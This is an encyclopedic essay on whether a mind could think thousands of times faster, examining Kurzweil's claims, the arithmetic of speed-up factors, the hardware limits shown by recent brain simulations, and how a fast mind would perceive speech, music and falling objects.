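# Thinking thousands of times faster, and what an accelerated stream of consciousness would be like

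## What is claimed when someone says a mind could think thousands of times faster?

An accelerated mind is a hypothetical mind that does what a human mind does in a small fraction of the time. Engineers might build an artificial intelligence on the general plan of the brain, or copy a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour (a brain emulation), and then run it on fast hardware. They might also connect a living brain to electronic circuits that take over part of its work. Nobody has yet run a human mind on a computer at any speed, but since the 1980s some computer scientists and philosophers have predicted that accelerated minds will one day think thousands or millions of times faster than people do.

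The prediction is of interest partly because fast thinkers would get a lot done, and partly because it raises a question about their own experience. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human's gets through a year's worth of human thinking in about nine hours. Has it lived through a year? The natural answer is yes, and the writers who made the prediction famous tended to assume so.

The best known of them is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early speech-recognition and music-synthesis machines and later became a researcher at Google. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in about 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. He has made claims about fast minds for about 25 years, and their wording has changed in important ways.

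### Kurzweil's statements, 1999 to 2024

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would have the human abilities needed to pass the Turing test, meaning that it would converse by text so well that judges could not tell it from a person. He kept that date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Passing the test does not require unusual speed. Kurzweil points out that a machine would, if anything, have to hide its speed, because instant answers to hard mathematical problems would give it away. His prediction is therefore about when a machine might think like a person, and any claim about how fast it would then think needs a separate argument.

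Kurzweil (2001) made that argument in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He asked readers to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than any alive today and working a thousand times faster, because information moves faster through their mostly nonbiological brains. "One year would be like a millennium," he wrote. These scientists would soon redesign their own minds to think even faster, and once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

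A million hours is 114 years, so a millionfold increase in speed would by itself deliver roughly Kurzweil's century of progress in an hour, with scientists no cleverer than today's. The extra factor of a million for intelligence adds nothing. The same goes for the millennium in a year. The figures for intelligence are probably included for effect, since nobody has a scale on which one scientist is a thousand times as intelligent as another, though Kurzweil may have been cautious in his estimates. Speed can be measured, at least in simple cases, so the claim about speed is worth examining by itself.

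In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) reused the passage almost word for word but changed the sentence about the millennium to "One chronological year would be like a millennium for them." A reader could take the 2001 sentence to be about output, meaning that these people would finish in a year what would otherwise take a thousand. By adding "chronological" and "for them", Kurzweil seems to be describing the year from the scientists' own point of view.

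Kurzweil's plainest statement about how time would seem to a fast mind comes in the same book, in the comic dialogue that ends the first chapter. The speakers include Kurzweil, as "Ray"; a woman called Molly; George, a machine intelligence from 2048; and Timothy Leary, the 1960s advocate of psychedelic drugs. Ray says that a nonbiological intelligence built like a human brain, but with the circuitry of 2004, would think at least a million times faster. Leary concludes that "subjective time would be expanded", and Ray replies, "Exactly." Molly asks what the machines will do with all that time, and George says he has all the human knowledge on the Internet to get through. Later she worries that if she joined the machines she would die of boredom in that "vast expanse of subjective time", and George promises not to let that happen.

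The exchange contains an inference from faster thinking to more subjective time and a one-word endorsement of it, with no reasoning in between. Molly's worry about centuries of boredom depends on the same inference, because someone would have to experience centuries to be bored for that long.

Kurzweil also made a more modest claim about speed in *The Singularity*, a talk that the website Edge published when he was 53. He said that people with nonbiological connections in their brains would "think faster", and that teachers could educate machines hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. A machine might get a twenty-year education in a few weeks or days. At three hundred times the normal rate, twenty years of schooling would take about twenty-four days, and at a thousand times, a little over seven. But a machine educated this quickly need not experience twenty years of lessons. Kurzweil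 also expects machines to copy knowledge directly from one another, so a machine could acquire French from another machine without going through the lessons.

Some claims apply similarly large numbers to computing power or intelligence. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), Kurzweil imagined a human brain "enhanced a millionfold by neural implants". He did not say in that sentence that people would have a million times as much experience. In 2024 he wrote that people would augment themselves with millions of times the computational power that biology gave them, and would extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". In the introduction and opening chapter, where these phrases occur, the millions measure computing power and intelligence. He does say there that the change will expand consciousness so profoundly that it is hard to comprehend. But an expanded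 consciousness could be richer or take in more at once without making an afternoon feel longer.

### Faster parts, more computing, faster history

In his forecasts, Kurzweil conflates three quantities that can grow separately: the speed of a machine's parts, the total amount of computing it does, and the pace at which technology changes society.

Comparing parts gives the largest ratios. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the brain's basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. Even if this ratio is right, a mind made of fast parts is not necessarily a fast mind. If an electronic component works ten million times faster than a neuron, but a computer needs ten thousand sequential steps to reproduce one step of the neuron, the emulated neuron runs only a thousand times faster than the original. With a less efficient program, it could easily run slower than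 the original. The mind's speed therefore depends on how it uses the chip as well as on how fast the chip is.

Total computing power is a different matter again. In his 2001 essay Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity as follows: 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections for each neuron, times 200 calculations a second in each connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Written generally,

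total computing = number of connections × calculations per second in each connection.

A machine can reach a million times the brain's total either by running each connection a million times faster or by having a million times as many connections running at the brain's speed. Kurzweil described the second approach in the Edge talk, where he imagined people with a hundred trillion connections "times a million". The result would be a very large mind, but not necessarily a fast one. Similarly, a thousand mathematicians do a thousand times as much mathematics as one does, without any of them thinking faster.

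Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power don't favour faster minds over more minds. In 2001 he projected that by about 2049 a thousand dollars would buy 2 × 10²⁶ calculations a second, which he equated with ten billion human brains. If his estimate of the brain is right, such a machine could run ten billion minds at ordinary speed, or ten million at a thousand times ordinary speed if its individual components were fast enough. His 2024 figure, that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out, likewise measures the price of computing and doesn't show how fast a mind could run.

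Kurzweil's claim about history concerns the rate of technical progress, not the speed of chips or brains. He holds that this rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the first 100 of those years will take only 25 calendar years. Both figures follow if each decade runs at twice the pace of the one before. Ten years at double the 2000 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. Ten full decades make 20,460.

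Progress can accelerate in this way without anybody thinking faster. By Kurzweil's account, the pace had been rising for thousands of years, from sharpened stones to the World Wide Web, and people had the same slow neurons throughout. Better tools and more accumulated knowledge made the difference. Kurzweil needs fast minds to explain how the acceleration will continue. He concedes that unenhanced humans would at some point be unable to think fast enough to keep up, but says that thinkers with nonbiological brains will take over from there.

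So neither a larger computer nor a century of faster progress is evidence about the pace of anyone's stream of consciousness, the succession of a subject's experiences over time. Faster components might be, if they also sped up the processes of thought and the mind they made up were conscious. Even then, a stream in which experiences follow one another more quickly would not obviously seem longer to the subject.

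### The speed-up factor

The simplest measure of an accelerated mind is its speed-up factor, written *k*: the number of times faster its processes run than the same processes in a normal human brain. If a chain of thought that takes a person ten minutes takes the machine 0.6 seconds, then *k* is 1,000. The rule for converting one kind of time into the other is a multiplication:

processing time = *k* × clock time.

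"Processing time" here means the time an ordinary brain would need to do the mental processing that happens in a given stretch of clock time. The table applies the rule to a modest speed-up and to the two figures Kurzweil favours.

| Speed-up factor | A clock second holds | A clock hour holds | A clock day holds | A year of thought takes | Eighty years of thought take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 hours | 10 days | 36.5 days | 8 years |
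| 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 42 days | 2.7 years | 8 hours 46 minutes | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 114 years | 2,700 years | 32 seconds | 42 minutes |

The difference between thinking a thousand times faster and a million times faster is easy to underrate. A mind started on a Monday morning would complete the thinking of a long human life by the middle of the following month at a thousand times normal speed, and before lunch that day at a million. These figures include time asleep. If the emulated person still sleeps eight hours in every twenty-four, the 42 days they live through in one clock hour at the thousandfold speed contain only about 28 days of waking thought.

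Kurzweil's scientists do not clearly meet a condition in the definition of *k*. Measuring how many times faster a process runs requires the same process in a normal brain as a standard. An exact emulation of a person meets this condition because it goes through the same steps as the original. But a mind a thousand times more intelligent than any human would presumably think many thoughts that no human brain has ever gone through, so there is no human time to divide by. One could still ask how long a human would need to solve the same problems, but that compares only results, and a machine may reach the same result by an entirely different and much shorter route. For example, a pocket calculator does long division faster than any person, but this does not show that it does a person's thinking at high speed.

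Speed-ups also differ in how much of the mind they affect. In a uniform speed-up, every process accelerates by the same factor, so their relative timing stays the same. If recognising a face used to take half as long as recalling the name, it still does. In a partial speed-up, only some processes accelerate. A person might, for instance, calculate and remember at a thousand times the normal rate while her feelings rose and faded at their usual rate.

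Kurzweil has described both arrangements without distinguishing them. The machine in the 2005 dialogue, built like a brain but from electronic circuits, is at least a candidate for uniform speed-up. The enhanced human he described in 2024 would speed up only partly, if at all. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles complex thought, to further layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. By his figures, the biological part would still run at several hundred cycles a second, while the digital part would run at several billion. A single *k* for the whole person would be misleading, and it is far from clear whose time, if anyone's, would expand.

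### How other writers state the claim

Several authors besides Kurzweil have made a prediction of this kind, and they commit themselves to different things.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version in *Mind Children* (1988). He imagined a surgeon who moves a patient's mind from the brain into a computer, a layer at a time, while the patient stays awake. The computer runs slowly during the operation to keep the simulation in step with what remains of the brain. Afterwards, the patient can turn up the speed and think and react a thousand times faster. This is a nearly pure case of uniform speed-up, since the patient gains only speed.

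In a 1993 passage that Kurzweil reprints, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge observed that natural selection has to test solutions in the world, whereas people can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such tests at much higher speeds would mark a break with the human past as radical as the one between humans and the lower animals. Vinge is comparing speeds of problem-solving here. His first comparison cannot be about how long anything seems, because natural selection has no experience of time.

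In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, argued that physics allows a brain that computes a million times as fast as ours. He wrote that a human mind sped up that much would do a subjective year of thinking for every 31 seconds that passed outside. The number matches the table above, allowing for rounding. Calling the year "subjective" adds a claim about experience that does not follow from the arithmetic.

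In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example was an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Those times are about right. At that speed, ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds, and nearly six years of work would take five hours. The definition doesn't mention experience, so a system could meet it without being conscious.

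For David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, the speed is something that could feed on itself. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) he set out the argument for a "speed explosion". Suppose that the designers of computer chips need two years to double the speed of their product. Now let the designers themselves be machines of human ability that run on the chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals add up as

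2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which, on paper, speed is infinite. No real process would follow the series to its end, because physics would halt it at some finite speed. What the series brings out is that from the designers' side nothing speeds up: every doubling costs them the same two years of processing time. Chalmers keeps this apart from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. In principle, he says, either could happen without the other.

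All five differ over how fast a mind could think and how it would reach that speed, but their claims about *processing* don't conflict with anyone else's. The difficulty arises when an author occasionally uses the word "subjective" and moves from what a machine does to what time is like for it.

### Clock time, judged time and felt time

Describing time for a fast mind requires more than one notion of duration. Objective duration is how long something lasts by a clock that travels with the subject. The clock has to travel with the subject because of relativity. An astronaut on a very fast ship ages less than people on Earth, but so does everything else on board, including the clock, so the astronaut notices nothing odd. An accelerated mind, by contrast, can sit on a desk next to an ordinary wall clock, and that clock measures the objective duration of everything that happens in it.

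Subjective duration is how long something lasts from the subject's point of view. Discussions of fast minds rely heavily on the term, but it has no agreed meaning and is commonly used for two different things. Judged duration is a belief or estimate about how much time has passed. A woman in a dentist's waiting room who thinks she has been there for forty minutes, when the clock shows twenty, has misjudged the duration. Felt duration is the supposed conscious experience of time passing at a certain rate. If she says the twenty minutes dragged, she may mean that they had a certain quality as she sat through them, beyond her mistaken estimate. Some would say she is really describing her boredom and her frequent glances at the door, and it is disputed whether felt duration exists apart from such things.

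The same questions apply to an accelerated mind. Suppose an emulation of this woman runs at a speed-up factor of 1,000 for one clock hour, in a simulated house with a garden, and the simulation keeps pace with her. The objective duration is an hour, and the processing amounts to 42 days. If she has counted simulated sunsets, she will say that six weeks have passed. If she can see the laboratory's wall clock and knows her own speed, she can work out that it was an hour, and she will be right about that too. Her judged duration therefore depends partly on which clock she consults and what she thinks she is estimating.

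None of this establishes how long the hour *felt*, or whether there is a fact about that. Her report of six weeks is good evidence about her memory and beliefs, but she would give the same report whichever theory of felt duration is true, because the emulation goes through the same steps as a woman who lived through six ordinary weeks.

Kurzweil's view of consciousness makes the problem sharper than he acknowledges in the dialogue. In 2001 he wrote that no objective test can conclusively settle whether something is conscious, because outsiders can measure only the correlates of experience, such as behaviour and the activity of a brain's components. The speed-up factor is one of these correlates. An engineer could measure how quickly one process follows another but, by Kurzweil's own argument, could not measure the expanded subjective time to which Ray says "Exactly". Kurzweil expects that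 people will in practice believe what intelligent machines tell them about their inner lives, but he calls this a political prediction and not a philosophical argument. Some people may well believe a machine that says it has experienced a very long stretch of time, but they could be wrong.

The claim that a mind thinks a thousand times faster is about its processes. Concluding that it also experiences a thousand times as much time requires a further principle, such as that experienced time is proportional to the amount of processing in the mind. Someone who thinks experienced time matches clock time instead will say that Kurzweil's scientists live through one extraordinarily crowded year. The two sides could disagree about this even if they agreed on every laboratory measurement.

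## Could any hardware run a mind that much faster?

The case for very large speed-ups starts from the slowness of the brain's parts. A neuron sends out electrical pulses, or spikes, at most hundreds of times a second, while the transistors in a processor switch billions of times a second. Signals travel along axons, the fibres that link neurons, at about 100 metres a second. Kurzweil compared that with electronic signals, which move at close to the speed of light, and got a ratio of at least three million to one. In 2005 he wrote that chips ran at a few gigahertz (billions of cycles a second), and he expected molecular circuits to reach terahertz speeds, hundreds of times faster.

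The argument does establish that no known law of physics ties thinking to the brain's pace, which is set by ions crossing cell membranes. But real machines run far slower, relative to the brain, than the speed of their parts would suggest.

### Why a fast chip is not a fast brain

The clearest measurements come from simulations of small pieces of brain tissue. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex at 22.7 times the speed of living tissue, a record for that model. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, the connections between neurons. The chips run at 1.85 gigahertz, about nine million times the rate of a neuron that fires 200 times a second, but the simulated tissue ran only 22.7 times faster than living tissue.

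Each neural event takes many machine operations, which accounts for much of the difference. The program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At the record speed, one step takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,000 clock cycles. In that time the chips have to update every neuron, collect the spikes, send them to the right processors and add each spike's effect to the neurons that receive it, 3,880 on average. The model neurons are very simple. They add up their inputs, leak a little charge and fire at a threshold. A model that tracked the chemistry of each cell would need many more operations.

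The brain also does all this in parallel. Each of its neurons is its own processor, whereas each of the machine's 5,888 processor cores had to handle about thirteen neurons. Adding chips didn't help. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number from four to eight, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time. Updating the neurons had been the smallest part of the work. The time goes mainly to moving data, which has further to travel when the model is spread over more chips. Extra hardware makes it easier to simulate a bigger piece of brain, but it doesn't reliably make the same piece run faster.

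Faster chips would help, but clock rates have barely moved since Kurzweil wrote in 2005. The record simulation of 2026 ran at no more than the "few gigahertz" he described, and his terahertz processors have not arrived. Heat is a large part of the reason. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) notes that engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats, and that the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also cites an economic study finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip by spending vastly more on research. This counts against Chalmers's speed explosion, in which every doubling takes the designers the same two years of work.

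These chips run at 1.85 gigahertz and take six clock cycles to read one item from memory. If every 0.1-millisecond step needs at least one such read, even perfect software could not run the simulation faster than about 31,000 times real time. At a million times real time, each step would have to finish in less than a fifth of a clock cycle.

Engineers can get round this limit by building circuits that physically behave like neurons, with no program to step through. BrainScaleS-2, an analogue research chip from Heidelberg, runs its artificial neurons roughly a thousand times faster than living ones, so *k* = 1,000 is plausible for a small network. Larger networks are harder to build because each chip has only 131,072 synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that their square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips. A whole brain with 100 trillion synapses would need over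 700 million, all exchanging signals at a thousand times the natural rate.

Any part of the system that stays slow also limits the rest. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and one-tenth can't, Thorstad points out, the whole can become only ten times faster. For steps that have to happen one after another, the rule is

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the original time taken by the steps that stay slow).

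To reach a thousandfold speed-up, engineers would have to accelerate at least 99.9 per cent of the work, and to reach a millionfold speed-up, at least 99.9999 per cent.

Nobody knows yet which brain processes would have to be sped up to make a mind run faster. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, suspects there are many. Brains have large, slow electrical rhythms as well as spikes, and he favours the view that the two affect each other, so a spike that comes slightly earlier or later may join the activity of a different group of neurons. He uses this to argue that a computer program probably couldn't have experiences like ours. An engineer who rejects that conclusion would still have to get the timing right, because a uniform speed-up has to accelerate the rhythms along with the spikes.

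### The light-delay limit

Suppose a signal goes from one part of the brain to another and back as part of some mental loop that takes 100 milliseconds. At *k* = 1,000,000 the same loop has to finish in 100 nanoseconds. Light covers 30 metres in that time, so the two parts can be at most 15 metres apart, and that leaves no time for either part to do anything with the signal. In general,

greatest separation = (speed of light × normal loop time) ÷ (2 × *k*).

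The table shows this calculation for the 100-millisecond loop. The last column gives the processing time that passes during a signal's round trip to a computer 1,000 kilometres away, which takes at least 6.7 milliseconds of clock time.

| Speed-up factor | The loop must finish in | Parts can lie at most | A 2,000 km round trip uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km apart | 0.067 seconds |
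| 1,000 | 100 microseconds | 15 km apart | 6.7 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 15 metres apart | 1 hour 51 minutes |

These figures are generous. Light in optical fibre travels about a third slower than in a vacuum, and a fast axon can carry a signal about 15 centimetres, the width of the brain, in about 1.5 milliseconds. If the emulation has to preserve delays that short, a machine running a million times faster can be at most about 45 centimetres across.

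Switching equipment adds its own delay. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain simulation on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer whose network takes 1.07 microseconds to pass a message over a single hop, or 2.14 microseconds for a round trip. A mind at *k* = 1,000 would lose about two milliseconds of processing time per round trip, which is probably short enough to fit in a 100-millisecond loop. At *k* = 1,000,000, it would lose over two seconds.

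The limit applies to Kurzweil's idea of joining the brain to the cloud. In *How to Create a Mind* he expected wireless devices the size of blood cells to make the connection. A data centre 1,000 kilometres away is close enough for a person thinking at normal speed, because the 6.7-millisecond round trip is short compared with most of what a brain does. But if the part in the cloud runs at *k* = 1,000, it can do 6.7 seconds' worth of normal-speed processing in the time a signal takes to reach the brain and return.

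Moving the data centre next door would not solve the problem, because the biological brain would still need 100 milliseconds to respond, which is 100 seconds for a digital part running a thousand times faster. The digital part would have to either spend nearly all its time waiting or think without the biological brain. Kurzweil's cloud could give a person far more capacity, but it's hard to see how it could make the whole person think a thousand times faster while their thinking still depends on the biological brain.

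### What speed would cost

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the fullest account of how fast emulated people would run. Hanson imagines an economy in which companies can copy emulated workers, or "ems", as easily as software, until competition pushes their wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware they run on. In that economy, nobody would run an em faster than its work justifies. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because a faster em uses more processors at once and a slower one can share them. At very low speeds, storing the mind accounts for most of the cost, and at very high speeds, communication delays make each further increase more expensive. He guesses that a typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed. Managers might run faster than the people under them, and retired ems much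 slower because that costs less.

If cost is proportional to speed, a year of thought costs the same whether it takes a year or nine hours. An employer with a thousand days of work to do could run a thousand copies for a day or one em a thousand times faster, for the same money. The fast em would not have to coordinate with anybody, which is a good reason to choose speed. But Hanson's thousandfold figure is a guess about an imagined economy, and the range over which cost stays proportional to speed may be much narrower than he assumes. For Schöfmann and colleagues, cost stopped being proportional to speed when they went from four chips to eight.

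Their energy measurements allow a rough estimate of the bill. Delivering one spike to one receiving neuron cost 13.16 nanojoules. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives the usual round numbers for a human brain: 20 watts of power, 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and a thousand trillion synapses. Take the lower number of synapses and let every neuron fire 3.2 times a second, as in the simulated cortex. Then

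10¹⁴ synapses × 3.2 spikes a second × 13.16 nanojoules ≈ 4.2 megawatts.

That is about 210,000 times what a brain uses, for a mind running at normal speed. At ten US cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a year of thought would cost about $3.7 million, compared with about $18 at the brain's own efficiency.

The power needed rises in proportion to the speed-up. At *k* = 1,000 the mind would draw 4.2 gigawatts, about as much as four large nuclear reactors produce, and at *k* = 1,000,000 it would draw 4.2 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity consumption. Because of the light-delay limit, the hardware for a millionfold speed-up would also have to fit into a space about 15 metres across. A sphere of that size would have to shed nearly a hundred times as much heat per square metre as the surface of the Sun.

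Hardware could physically be much less wasteful. If it were as efficient as the brain, it would need 20 megawatts at *k* = 1,000,000, and the same sphere would then give off less heat per square metre than an electric hotplate. Physics allows even greater efficiency. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and on the assumptions above a brain uses about twenty million times that for each spike it delivers to a synapse. So heat rules out a millionfold speed-up on anything like today's chips, but a much more efficient technology might still make one possible.

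### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Running a human mind a thousand times faster requires first being able to run one at all. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The report distinguishes a simulation, which need only produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

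Strictly speaking, only an emulation has a speed-up factor, and the people trying to build one are still working on worms and flies. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of several adult fruit flies. They have also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish, but are still correcting the wiring diagrams. Some worm models control a simulated body and reproduce particular behaviours. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of the whole fly brain with roughly 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. But wiring alone doesn't determine how strongly one neuron affects another, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

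The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish.

Researchers have simulated brains at human scale, but nobody has emulated one. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's computing nodes. They based the broad layout on brain scans and drew the individual connections at random from statistical distributions, so the model does not copy any particular person's brain. It also cannot learn, because its synapses never change. Because storage was tight, the program can regenerate connections from random seeds when needed. This saves a lot of memory, but it would be useless for emulating a particular person, whose memories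 probably depend on exactly which connections are strong and which are weak. Schöfmann and colleagues kept every synapse on the chip, and doing that for a human brain would take about 1.3 million of their chips.

Estimates of raw computing power mislead because they leave out storage. In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. LineShine sustained more than 200 times that rate, but it needed at least 4,608 nodes to hold the full model. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. Feng and colleagues don't report how fast their simulated brain ran compared with a real one.

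Schöfmann and colleagues collected the best published speed for the small piece of cortex on each kind of hardware. The main results are below.

| Hardware | Year | Speed compared with living tissue |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a machine built for simulating neurons | 2019 | 1 times |
| Two nodes of conventional processors | 2022 | 1.9 times |
| One graphics card | 2023 | 3.7 times |
| Thirty-five boards of reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 20 times |
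| Four Graphcore machine-learning chips | 2026 | 22.7 times |

The researchers who build these models hope for a hundredfold speed-up, but only for simplified versions of about a millionth of the brain's neurons. Other models run slower than the brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* mentions one that needs about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds of brain activity. With every core busy, that takes about sixteen minutes, or roughly a hundredth of natural speed.

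None of this rules out a human emulation at *k* = 1,000, but it looks like a very hard engineering problem. A millionfold speed-up needs hardware that is small, dense and far more efficient than anything on sale.

### Words per second and bits per second

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, already produce text much faster than people do. English speakers talk at roughly 150 words a minute and read silently at roughly 240. A model that produces 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, a common commercial rate, writes about 4,500 words a minute, which is thirty times the speed of speech and nearly twenty times the speed of reading. On specialised chips, some models exceed 1,000 tokens a second. These figures don't measure how much faster a mind could run, because a language model is not a copy of a brain, and the operator can slow its text by serving more customers on the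 same chips. If a language model has a stream of consciousness at all, the speed of its text doesn't show how fast that stream runs, just as a person who switches from a pen to a keyboard may write twice as fast without thinking twice as fast.

Human output is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks as different as typing, perception and memory, and estimated that people process about 10 bits of information a second in all of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. For example, a fast typist might hit ten keys a second. Each letter of English carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it fairly predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

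One objection to the estimate is that it leaves out most of what a brain does. Pressing a key slightly harder, or blinking between two keystrokes, isn't counted because the text comes out the same. Someone who talks while walking over rough ground constantly adjusts her balance, but a count of her words includes none of those adjustments. The number would be an even worse measure of experience. A man who sits quietly through a two-hour film makes hardly any choices, so his behaviour carries almost no information, but he has certainly been conscious of a great deal.

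If 10 bits a second is a limit on decisions, though, it makes speeding up a living brain by wiring it to a computer harder. Extra electrodes can carry more signals in and out, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* cautions that the person's rate of making decisions may not increase to match, and the added capacity doesn't help much if the brain has nothing new to send.

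## What would the outside world be like to a fast mind?

Suppose engineers overcame these obstacles and ran a human mind at *k* = 1,000, connected to a camera and a microphone in an ordinary room where everything else happened at normal speed. This is the easiest kind of accelerated mind to imagine, and people imagined it long before computers existed.

### Lives that last a month

The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer worked out a detailed answer in a lecture he published in 1864. He estimated that a person takes between a tenth and a sixth of a second to become aware of a sense impression, which gives six to ten moments of life in every second. He thought that people measure all other times against these moments without noticing.

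Von Baer then imagined people whose pulse and perception run a thousand times faster than ours, and whose 80-year lives pass in 29 days. They could easily follow a musket ball in flight, since at 400 metres a second it would seem to move at 40 centimetres a second. Someone born at new moon would see the moon grow full in middle age and disappear in old age, and would conclude that all later nights would be dark. They would know about snow only from old books, and might doubt it, as some of von Baer's contemporaries doubted the ice ages.

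Von Baer then shortened life by another factor of a thousand, to about 42 minutes. A philosopher born at six on a summer evening would tell his grandchildren that the sun was sinking, the air was getting colder and the world would soon end. To him, grass and flowers would never change. He would have to infer that animals move, as we do with the stars, because he could not see it happen. Von Baer also imagined the reverse. Somebody living a thousand times slower than we do would see a year go by in what felt like under nine hours, with the grass visibly growing and the sun crossing the sky in about a minute. Von Baer thought this slow view was truer, because nature has unlimited time and things look permanent to us only because we observe them so briefly.

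Some of the mistakes von Baer's fast people make come from their short lives. He keeps the total amount of inner life fixed, so a faster life has to be shorter. An emulation at *k* = 1,000 need not stop after 29 days, so it would see the moon come back. It would wait 81 years of processing time from one full moon to the next, and a twelve-hour night would last more than a year.

William James borrowed the thought experiment for *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), imagining a being who can notice 10,000 separate events in a second instead of ten. He conflated von Baer's two fast cases, so this being, a thousand times faster than us, already finds the movements of animals too slow to see. He also wrote that summers and winters would pass like quarters of an hour at a thousandth of our speed, but they would actually last about two hours each.

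James added the idea of the specious present to von Baer's account. He held that a person is always directly aware of a short stretch of time, which seems to be there all at once as "now", and he thought a person could distinctly take in a dozen seconds at most. Creatures might differ in how long this stretch is and in how finely they divide it. If a mind divided time ten times more finely, and its impressions also faded ten times sooner, its present would feel as full as ours but contain a tenth of the real events. James compared this to looking through a microscope, where fewer things are in view, each takes up more room, and whatever has slipped out of view seems unnaturally far away.

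### A word, a note and a cup

A fast mind would find it very hard to listen to people. A spoken word lasts about 0.4 seconds, which at *k* = 1,000 is 6 minutes 40 seconds of processing time, and a ten-word sentence would take over an hour. If the specious present shrinks along with everything else, even James's upper figure of a dozen seconds, now counted in processing time, would hold only 3 per cent of a word. By the time the last sound arrived, the first would be several minutes old, and the listener would have to piece the word together from memory.

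Musical notes would no longer sound like notes. The A that orchestras tune to vibrates 440 times a second, and at *k* = 1,000 one vibration would seem to take 2.3 seconds. People hear a vibration as a tone only when it repeats at least about twenty times a second, so the fast mind would perceive a slow rise and fall in air pressure, if its ear registered anything. In a similar calculation, von Baer put the highest tone that people can hear at 18,000 vibrations between two heartbeats. His imagined people who live only a month would get 18, which they would hear as a very deep hum, and they would hear no lower tones.

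For a falling object the rule is

processing time = *k* × √(2 × height ÷ *g*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. A cup dropped from one metre lands after 0.45 seconds, or about seven and a half minutes at *k* = 1,000. It would hardly seem to fall at first. After half that time it would have dropped only 25 centimetres, because a falling object covers three-quarters of the distance in the second half of the fall.

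H. G. Wells got this right in *The New Accelerator* (1901). Professor Gibberne invents a drug that speeds up the whole body, and he and the narrator drink it. The narrator's heart beats a thousand times a second, so *k* is a little under 1,000. When Gibberne lets go of his glass, it seems to hang in the air. He explains that it is falling as fast as ever but has been falling for less than a hundredth of a second. A glass drops only half a millimetre in a hundredth of a second.

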